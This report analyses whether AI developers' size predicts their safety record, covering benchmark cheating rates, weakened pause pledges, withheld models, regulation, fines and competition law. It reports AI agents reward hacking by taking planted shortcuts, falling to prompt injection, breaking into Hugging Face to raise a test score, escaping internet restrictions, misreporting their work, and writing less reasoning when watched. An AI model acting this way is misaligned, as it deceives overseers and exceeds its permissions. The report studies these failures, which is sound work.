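Comparing Writer with Google may be the most useful way to judge whether size matters. Writer, a startup that sells to cautious business customers, may have to explain its product in detail to win them, while Google, whose products are already widely used, can reveal less. If so, the kind of customer explains the difference in how much they reveal better than the number of customers does. But Writer also had fewer rivals racing it to build the most powerful model, so it may have had less to lose by revealing its methods.

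### How the models behave

Testing the models avoids relying on what developers disclose, so a developer cannot improve its result by publishing a better policy. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score without doing the task. For example, a programming agent might alter the test meant to check its code.

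iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open models from the giant chipmaker Nvidia and the far smaller Z.ai were also among the worst.

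These results don't follow company size. Google has far more money than Anthropic, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 15 times as often as Anthropic's two models. But a single model may not be typical of its developer. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that models often learn to cheat in training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check.

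A second test, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives similar reason for caution. It gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories, such as mathematics, writing and chess. The researchers made clear that they expected honest work, but left a clue that led to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the agent had to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image file pointed to another file with the exact coordinates. The agent was counted as cheating only if it opened the second file, not if it just noticed the clue.

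| Model | Developer | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | | 46% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 75% |
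| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 78% |

On CheatBench, the gap between Anthropic's two models is 35 percentage points and the gap between OpenAI's two is 25. Company size can't explain a gap between two models from the same developer. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, DeepSeek's model cheated 75% of the time, the same rate as Alphabet's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although DeepSeek is much smaller than Alphabet.

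Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash in both tests, though the tests differ on which of those two is worse. The two tests' results are much further apart for OpenAI's Astra models and Anthropic's Fable models, but the tests used different versions of them. The newer versions may have improved a great deal, or Gray Swan's scenarios may have been easier to resist. Results also vary widely by task within CheatBench, where GPT-6 Astra never cheated at software engineering but always cheated at tedious calculations. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the particular opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

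The rankings differ for other kinds of behavior. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon best resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. An open model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the industry and helped create 12 of the 17 tests, so a lack of money or ignorance of the problem is unlikely to explain its model's result.

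These tests measure the results of safety work, not the effort or motive behind it. A developer might spend heavily and fail, or succeed because it happened to choose a good training method. Still, the variation in scores among models from the same company is hard to square with any theory that company size largely determines model safety. Much of that variation must come from decisions about individual models, such as how long to train them against cheating and when to release them.

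### Total effort and relative effort

Whether large developers do more for safety also depends on whether their investment is measured in total or relative to their size. In Tsoy's model, for example, the larger firm invests more in total but less per unit sold.

Suppose a large developer has 400 safety staff among 8,000 employees and a billion users, while a small one has 60 among 400 employees and 10 million users. The large developer has almost seven times as many safety staff, but they make up 5% of its workforce, compared with 15% at the small developer. It also has 4 safety staff for every 10 million users, compared with 60 at the small developer.

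For research that anyone can use, the total number of safety staff matters most, because 400 people will probably discover more than 60 people would. The share of the workforce that works on safety is a better measure of a company's priorities. Safety staff per user matters for work that grows with use, such as investigating complaints, but not for training a model to stop cheating, which a developer does once for all its users.

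Real figures of this kind are scarce. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators directly counts safety staff or spending, although its reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company named a trust and safety team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google, one of the largest companies in the study, and Inflection, one of the smallest, passed. OpenAI had the highest overall score but failed this indicator.

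The total number of failures also depends on how much a model is used. At cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, the two models would cheat about the same number of times if GPT-6.2 Astra did 64 times as many tasks. A regulator worried about ordinary failures might therefore focus most on a popular model that does well in tests.

For the worst dangers, a model's capabilities matter more than its number of users, since a single criminal might be enough to cause a catastrophe. DeepSeek had none of the ten most capable models when the institute chose which companies to grade, so its failing grade may reflect a smaller immediate danger than the same grade would at OpenAI or Anthropic. However, open weights can't be recalled if a danger is discovered later. By the same reasoning about capabilities, Anthropic's C+, the highest grade, could still be too low for the systems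 it was building. The institute graded companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, and no company got more than a D+ for preparing for the most extreme risks.

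## Do leading developers keep costly promises when rivals press?

A developer gives up little to keep a safety promise until the danger it covers is close. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised to stop work on a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those promises, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranked these four highest on safety. Its reviewers complained that the companies were shifting their own standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about catastrophic AI risk, but the companies' own documents support much of the finding.

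### Promises to stop, and their exceptions

Each company's safety framework also contains, or came to contain, wording that makes its safeguards depend on what other developers do.

| Developer | Promise to stop | How rivals can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | 2024: it "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
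| OpenAI | 2023: only models rated "high" risk or below, after safeguards, "can be developed further" | 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections | 2025: its adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones |
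| Meta | 2025: "stop development" of a model with critical risk | 2025: the risk is critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its safeguards when a rival cuts corners, but OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is therefore narrower than 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) suggests when it reads the clause as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does. Meta's wording doesn't mention rivals, but a model can hardly be the unique cause of a danger that a competitor's model has already created.

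Anthropic seems to have been the first of the four to write such an exception, in October 2024, when it earned much less than OpenAI or Google and was trying to catch up with both. Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Making a technical lead a condition for slowing down is broadly consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model.

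A company doesn't break a promise by rewriting it before it comes due. But the new wording lets the company move faster, and when the stated reason is competition, as in Kaplan's account, the change is at least a mild form of defection.

A conditional promise could work as a kind of grim trigger, because the threat to drop safeguards gives rivals a reason to keep theirs, but only if developers can see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI admitted in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. A company in that position could invoke its exception on suspicion alone.

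Size does little to separate these four companies. Google's parent was far richer than Anthropic, and both developers weakened their promises.

### Late and missing reports

Developers have also promised to publish the results of their safety tests. Several companies have failed to keep this promise, even though it should require only some staff time and at most a few weeks' wait.

Google, which had the richest parent of any leading developer, released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. The model led a popular chatbot ranking at the time. Google called the release experimental, although anyone could use it. OpenAI took about as long to publish its report on deep research, an agent it released in February 2025. That April, it released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model.

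xAI was much smaller than Google when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, but it described the model as the most intelligent in the world. Its report came out about six weeks later. xAI had also missed its own deadline, in May, for a finished safety framework.

Some of the longest delays were at smaller companies well behind the leaders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among them, but the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a full framework by June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grade the institute gave it, but Mistral's models were already open when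 it signed.

A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. We also can't compare these cases directly with later ones. In January 2026, a California law, SB 53, began requiring frameworks and reports from large developers, with the strictest rules for those with revenue above $500 million. If large companies publish more punctually from then on, the law may be the reason. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this law alongside its voluntary policy, so it can loosen one without changing the other.

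### The models that developers held back

In 2026 two of the companies that had weakened their promises also delayed or withheld valuable models.

| Decision | Size | Place in the race | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Third in compute at the end of 2025 | Several months ahead, by its own account | Part of its lead |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | First in compute at the end of 2025 and in chatbot visits | Slightly behind Anthropic | A launch planned for October |
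| Anthropic delays its next training run (November) | First in AI revenue | At or near the front | At least six weeks |

Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at hacking. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser, and could write a working attack for as little as $50. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their software first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

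This is the clearest case of a leader using its lead for safety, but Anthropic wasn't completely free to choose. When it publicly released a safer successor, Fable 5, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days, citing national security. A general release of Mythos in April might have brought the same response.

OpenAI's restraint followed a series of accidents. In July its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this forced the company to pause training. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. It later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

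About a week after that pause began, OpenAI canceled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to offer it in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor because it was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission (republished as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

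The timing was bad for OpenAI, because its annual conference for software developers was the next day and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. Stafford and colleagues would expect a company to gamble when it has just fallen slightly behind.

OpenAI probably lost little by canceling the model, though. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, planned to reuse the canceled model's foundations, and released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI may have withheld a faulty product for much the same reasons as any other company would.

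OpenAI was less cautious when the evidence was unclear. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told it that they could not determine whether another Astra model was safe. The model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when it detected that someone was reading. OpenAI released that model. OpenAI's size had barely changed between the two decisions, so a better explanation is that the tests of the other model found faults customers would notice, while these tests found only reasons for doubt. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, which slows its releases.

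### Six weeks, or two to three days

Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay on November 30, 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

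Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from other work to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But a delay that uses up much of a company's lead may do little to postpone the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.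 Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable. The wait is short, but it applies to every such model. Lifland estimates that keeping it in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a version of the same model and found that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

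Anthropic's delay was much less than a pause in Fudenberg and Koh's sense. The leader in their model stops increasing its capability until safety catches up. Anthropic postponed one stage of one model and kept selling others, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on November 9.

Outsiders also have to take most of the schedule on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Some evidence suggests the delay was real. In its October filing for a share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in the filing could have had legal consequences.

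### Asking everyone to slow down

While companies were weakening their promises to stop even if rivals continued, their staff and leaders were asking for a collective slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter urging the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter from their official accounts.

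Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support, and that President Donald Trump rejected the idea. The supporters included the heads of the richest developer and of one the institute graded among the least careful, so the endorsements are weak evidence of who would actually slow down.

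Earlier appeals had come with demanding conditions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI would pause only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to go first or specified what would trigger a pause. As Fudan University summarizes the reasoning in such a proposal, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. But a company that meant to keep racing could make the same offer without risk if it expected someone to refuse.

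In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each made a promise that didn't depend on other companies: they would let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, including Apollo Research, which was to have six people work there for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the promise, because the evaluators get only the access each task requires. OpenAI can also ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, though not just because a finding is unfavorable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic hasn't delivered full access either, since it too has trade secrets to protect. Both companies have therefore kept part of an inconvenient promise, and neither has clearly done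 more than the other.

### Who signed the Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, ten companies and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign.

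Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, but Microsoft, which is as rich as they are, did, so wealth alone doesn't explain who signed. Google and Meta may still sign, because the declaration remains open. Google was also planning a safety standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so its failure to sign in Paris doesn't show that it rejects cooperation in general.

Signing also required little of the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signers promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document is too weak. The signers promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It requires even less of some signers. Synthesia, which makes software for producing videos with artificial presenters, is unlikely ever to have to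 shut down a dangerous frontier model. Mistral's signature is hard to take as proof of care because the company had not yet fulfilled the promise it made in Seoul.

### How well size predicts the record

Smaller developers have also weakened or missed commitments, sometimes before Google did, which is not what we would expect if large companies were the most tempted. Google, which has a rich parent and plentiful chips, published a report late, added an exception for rivals and stayed out of the Paris Call. But Anthropic wrote its exception earlier, when it was much smaller, and Mistral and Z.ai missed their deadline by more than a year.

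The view that large companies are more careful fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra better than it fits Anthropic's decisions. Because ChatGPT had a huge number of users, OpenAI had more to lose from a deceptive model than a startup would. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, but it then restricted Mythos in April and delayed its next model in the autumn. Its revenue was growing very fast throughout, so growth alone can't explain both the dropped promise and the later caution.

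A company's place in the race explains somewhat more. Anthropic restricted Mythos when it was ahead, and all four companies weakened their promises while the contest was close. OpenAI's decision in September fits this pattern poorly, because OpenAI held back just after a rival had moved ahead. One possible reason, based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, is that each company should be more willing to slow down if it expects the other to do so. In the weeks before the decision, both had said they would moderate their own pace, and Anthropic's delay followed OpenAI's pause. But two companies acting within a few months of each other is weak evidence of reciprocity, especially since both were responding to the same run of accidents.

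How long a sacrifice lasts may matter more than any of this. The companies accepted delays of a few weeks or months, but withdrew promises that could have stopped them indefinitely. The simple repeated game shows why the two differ. With δ at 0.6, Small would accept a one-time loss of up to 1 to keep the agreement, but no more than 0.4 if the loss recurred every period. A developer of any size could therefore be willing to shelve one model but refuse to pause for as long as its safeguards took to finish.

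### Other reasons to hold back

Security explains part of what Anthropic did. Its new restricted computing clusters make its models harder to steal, which protects the public from criminals but also Anthropic from competitors. The company with the best model has the most to lose from theft, so it might delay training for this reason even if it cared only about profit.

Legal and political pressure had also grown. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed that the government could take a model off the market, and the government later imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. Governments also had their own grievances, since OpenAI's agents had gained access to Australian government and United Nations websites. A company that expects an order to withdraw a model gives up much less by withholding it voluntarily than it seems to.

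Critics suspected that Anthropic was seeking publicity. Amodei's September essay appeared two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the November essay appeared eleven days after trading began. Tech Trenches notes that the share price rose by about 7% that day, but that index funds also had to buy the shares then, so the essay's effect is unknown. The suspicion fits the essays better than the Mythos decision, because Anthropic was giving up sales for months before it had shares to promote. If customers or investors do reward restraint, a developer is less tempted to defect, whatever its motive.

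The comparison with small developers is the hardest to interpret, because many of them promised very little. DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments and had published no promise to pause that it could keep or break. A list of companies that broke promises will consist mostly of those that made ambitious ones. It will also miss restraint that companies don't announce, such as delaying a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both had commercial reasons to announce theirs.

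## How an agreement among unequal developers could hold

The right remedy depends on how size affects the incentive to cut safety. If large developers are the most tempted because rivals can't punish them, someone else has to punish them. If small or trailing developers are the most likely to break the agreement, a law that exempts them leaves out the companies that most need it. If the size of the prize drives the race, developers could agree in advance to share it. A remedy works only if it changes T, R or P enough to bring a developer's critical discount factor below its actual discount factor, δ.

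### Penalties from outside

The version of Large that rivals can hardly hurt has T = 50, R = 30 and P = 22, which gives a critical discount factor of 0.71. To lower that to Small's 0.50, P must fall to 10, since 20/(50 − 10) = 0.50. Regulators or customers would have to reduce Large's payoff by 12 in every period after a breach.

A single fine, imposed promptly, could have the same effect. At a δ of 0.5, losing 12 in every later period is worth 12 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 12 at the time of the breach. A fine of 12 in that period again gives (50 − 12 − 30)/(50 − 12 − 22) = 8/16 = 0.50. The fine is 40% of what the company earns per period under the agreement. The table compares a fine at this rate with a small fixed one.

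| Fine for a breach | Small | Large, ten times Small | Large, hard for rivals to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Fixed fine of 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 40% of one period's income | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The fixed fine deters Small but hardly affects Large. A fine set as a share of income deters Small and its tenfold copy equally, but deterring a developer that rivals can't hurt still takes a higher rate. A regulator can look up a company's revenue much more easily than it can measure how well rivals could retaliate.

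American state laws cap their fines at fixed amounts. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the limit at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Fines under the European Union's AI Act scale with company size, up to a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Suppose a period is a year and Large earns a profit of 30 on revenue of 150. A 3% fine would then be 4.5 and would lower Large's threshold only from 0.71 to 0.66. Lowering it to 0.50 would take a fine of 8%.

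These figures assume that the regulator detects every breach. If it detects only one in four, the fine must rise from 12 to 48, which is more than the company earns in a period. Better inspection can therefore deter breaches as effectively as a larger fine, and legislatures are unlikely to approve fines large enough to make up for very poor inspection.

An order to withdraw the model may work better, because developers with larger sales would automatically lose more. If a regulator removed the untested model after four of the eight weeks, Large's gain would fall from 20 to 10 and its threshold to 0.56. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to Stan, though that would not affect the developer's sales elsewhere.

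Customers could also punish a breach by leaving, but this developer's customers are reluctant to do so. Governments and other big buyers might do better by requiring test results before they sign a contract.

### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training by the same developer. Its strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds.

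| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, as adopted in 2024 |
| Revenue | $500 million | $500 million | No threshold |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

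The Act presumes that a model above the EU figure poses systemic risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, while all providers of general-purpose models must document them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security and outside testing.

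In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that a law in Illinois, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits. The fines in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that neglects its duties faces no fine under them.

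California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, for which the fixed costs of compliance can be a barrier to entry. But it also found that smaller or trailing companies might pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation. Several of the models support this concern. In Polborn's model, the least careful firm determines the risk for everyone, and in Kühn's, the smallest firm is the most tempted to cheat.

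A small fine might be enough to keep a small developer in the agreement. When δ was 0.45, Small broke the agreement, while the version of Large with more to lose kept it. A fine of 0.4, about 13% of what Small earns per period by cooperating, lowers Small's threshold from 0.50 to 0.44, so Small keeps the agreement too. If the law exempts Small from the fine, Small breaks the agreement, and it fails even though Large would have kept it.

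Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A startup that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing would count as small, however powerful its model. A developer whose revenue jumped from $400 million to $5 billion in a year would also count as small until the following January. New York's law originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the switch to revenue reduced the number of developers with extra duties.

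Regulators can tell from revenue which companies can afford fines and paperwork. Both states count the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a rich company can't avoid the rules by moving its model into a small subsidiary. New York also divides the regulator's costs proportionally among the large developers. This removes one obstacle in Ganslandt and colleagues' model, where a single leader had to pay for organizing the agreement.

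A compute threshold follows danger more closely, but capable models will increasingly fall below it as developers learn to get the same performance from less training. California requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027. A law could also require every developer of a dangerous model to test it, and spare small companies only the paperwork. Small developers then couldn't use the exemption to skip tests, though they might need help paying the fixed costs of a serious test program.

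### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, where it also makes developers more careful because they gain less from winning.

Let τ be the share that the winner gives away. The firms value these donations too, but less than money of their own. If donation enmity, e_d, is 0.4, each unit of the prize that the winner gives away is still worth 0.6 to every firm. A safe victory is then worth 1 − τe_d to the winner, and a loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_d). The clause has the same effect on the firms' choices as multiplying enmity by

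(1 − τ)/(1 − τe_d).

For the leader with the small lead (Δ = 0.1, e = 0.5), complete safety requires effective enmity to fall to 0.1, so the fraction must be 0.2. With e_d at 0.4, that means giving away 87% of the prize. A safe victory is then worth 0.65 to the winner and 0.59 to the loser. To overtake a completely safe leader, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.9, and doing so would be worth slightly less than 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can be completely safe without losing its lead.

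| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (Δ) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leader's safety without a clause | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smallest pledge that makes the leader completely safe | 87% | 29% |
| Leader's payoff without and with the clause | 0.20 and 0.65 | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| Follower's payoff without and with the clause | 0.10 and 0.59 | 0.40 and 0.53 |

Both firms gain in both cases, and they gain most in the close race. If they valued the donations less, with e_d at 0.7, the leader would still sign with a small lead but not with a large one.

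A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without an agreement has no reason to sign one, because it would give up part of the prize for nothing. In the standard case in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, with two firms, e at 0.5 and μ at 2, the model's assumptions put the leader in this position 56% of the time, even though the paper concludes that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. The firms would therefore need to bind themselves before they knew who was winning. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give alone, but a single refusal cancels the agreement. A winner might also become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

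The clause covers only an enormous final prize, not the ordinary profits from releasing each model a few weeks early, which tempt developers to defect in the repeated game.

### Payments between developers

A large developer could instead pay a small one to stay in the agreement. Suppose that, for the same pair with δ at 0.45, Large pays Small 0.2 at the end of each period in which Small has run its tests. Small's R rises to 3.2 and its threshold falls to (5 − 3.2)/(5 − 1) = 0.45, which makes it just willing to cooperate. The payment is less than 1% of Large's income, and Large would still be willing to cooperate if it had to pay 5.75. If Large paid in advance, Small could take the money and skip the tests, so the payment would have to rise to about 0.44.

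Payments from Small to Large don't work. With δ at 0.6, the version of Large that rivals can hardly hurt would need R to rise from 30 to 33.2. Small earns only 3 per period, which is less than the extra 3.2. Transfers can therefore keep a small developer in the agreement when it is tempted to defect, but a large developer in that position needs a penalty from outside.

The form of the payment also matters. A developer given free computing power could use it to speed up development instead of testing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes less careful whenever the follower gets closer. It would be safer to pay money only after an outside evaluator confirms the tests, or to provide the evaluator's time instead of money.

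### Agreements among a few developers

Large developers could also leave small ones out of the agreement. An agreement among three or four companies is easier to negotiate and monitor, but it lasts only while outsiders stay behind. Suppose the members are 12 months ahead of the best outsider and slow to half speed. If the outsider develops at full speed, it catches up in 12/(1 − 0.5), or 24 months. If it has fewer chips and develops at 70% of full speed, it needs 60 months, and at half speed or less it never catches up.

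The members may abandon the agreement long before then. If outsiders took enough customers to lower R from 30 to 25 for the tenfold version of Large, and nothing else changed, its critical discount factor would rise from 0.50 to 0.63, so at a δ of 0.6 it would break an agreement it used to keep.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, made about its own proposals, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at global coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China. Under the partial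 agreement, such controls would slow the outsider and give the members more time, but they would also give the outsider less reason to trust a later offer to join.

The members should be the developers with the most capable models, whether or not they are the largest companies. A small company at the frontier can undo the agreement at once, so it needs to join before a rich company that is a year behind. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of the French safety group SaferAI gave European regulators similar advice, to concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models.

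### The obstacle of competition law

Any agreement between rivals to delay product releases must also comply with competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means that no justification can make them legal.

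Much joint safety work is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, exchanging methods and setting technical standards. Under a US federal law on joint research, courts judge qualifying projects by the more lenient rule of reason, and plaintiffs can claim only their actual damages instead of the usual triple. In 2014, US antitrust enforcers also said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. But the research law excludes agreements that restrict output, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

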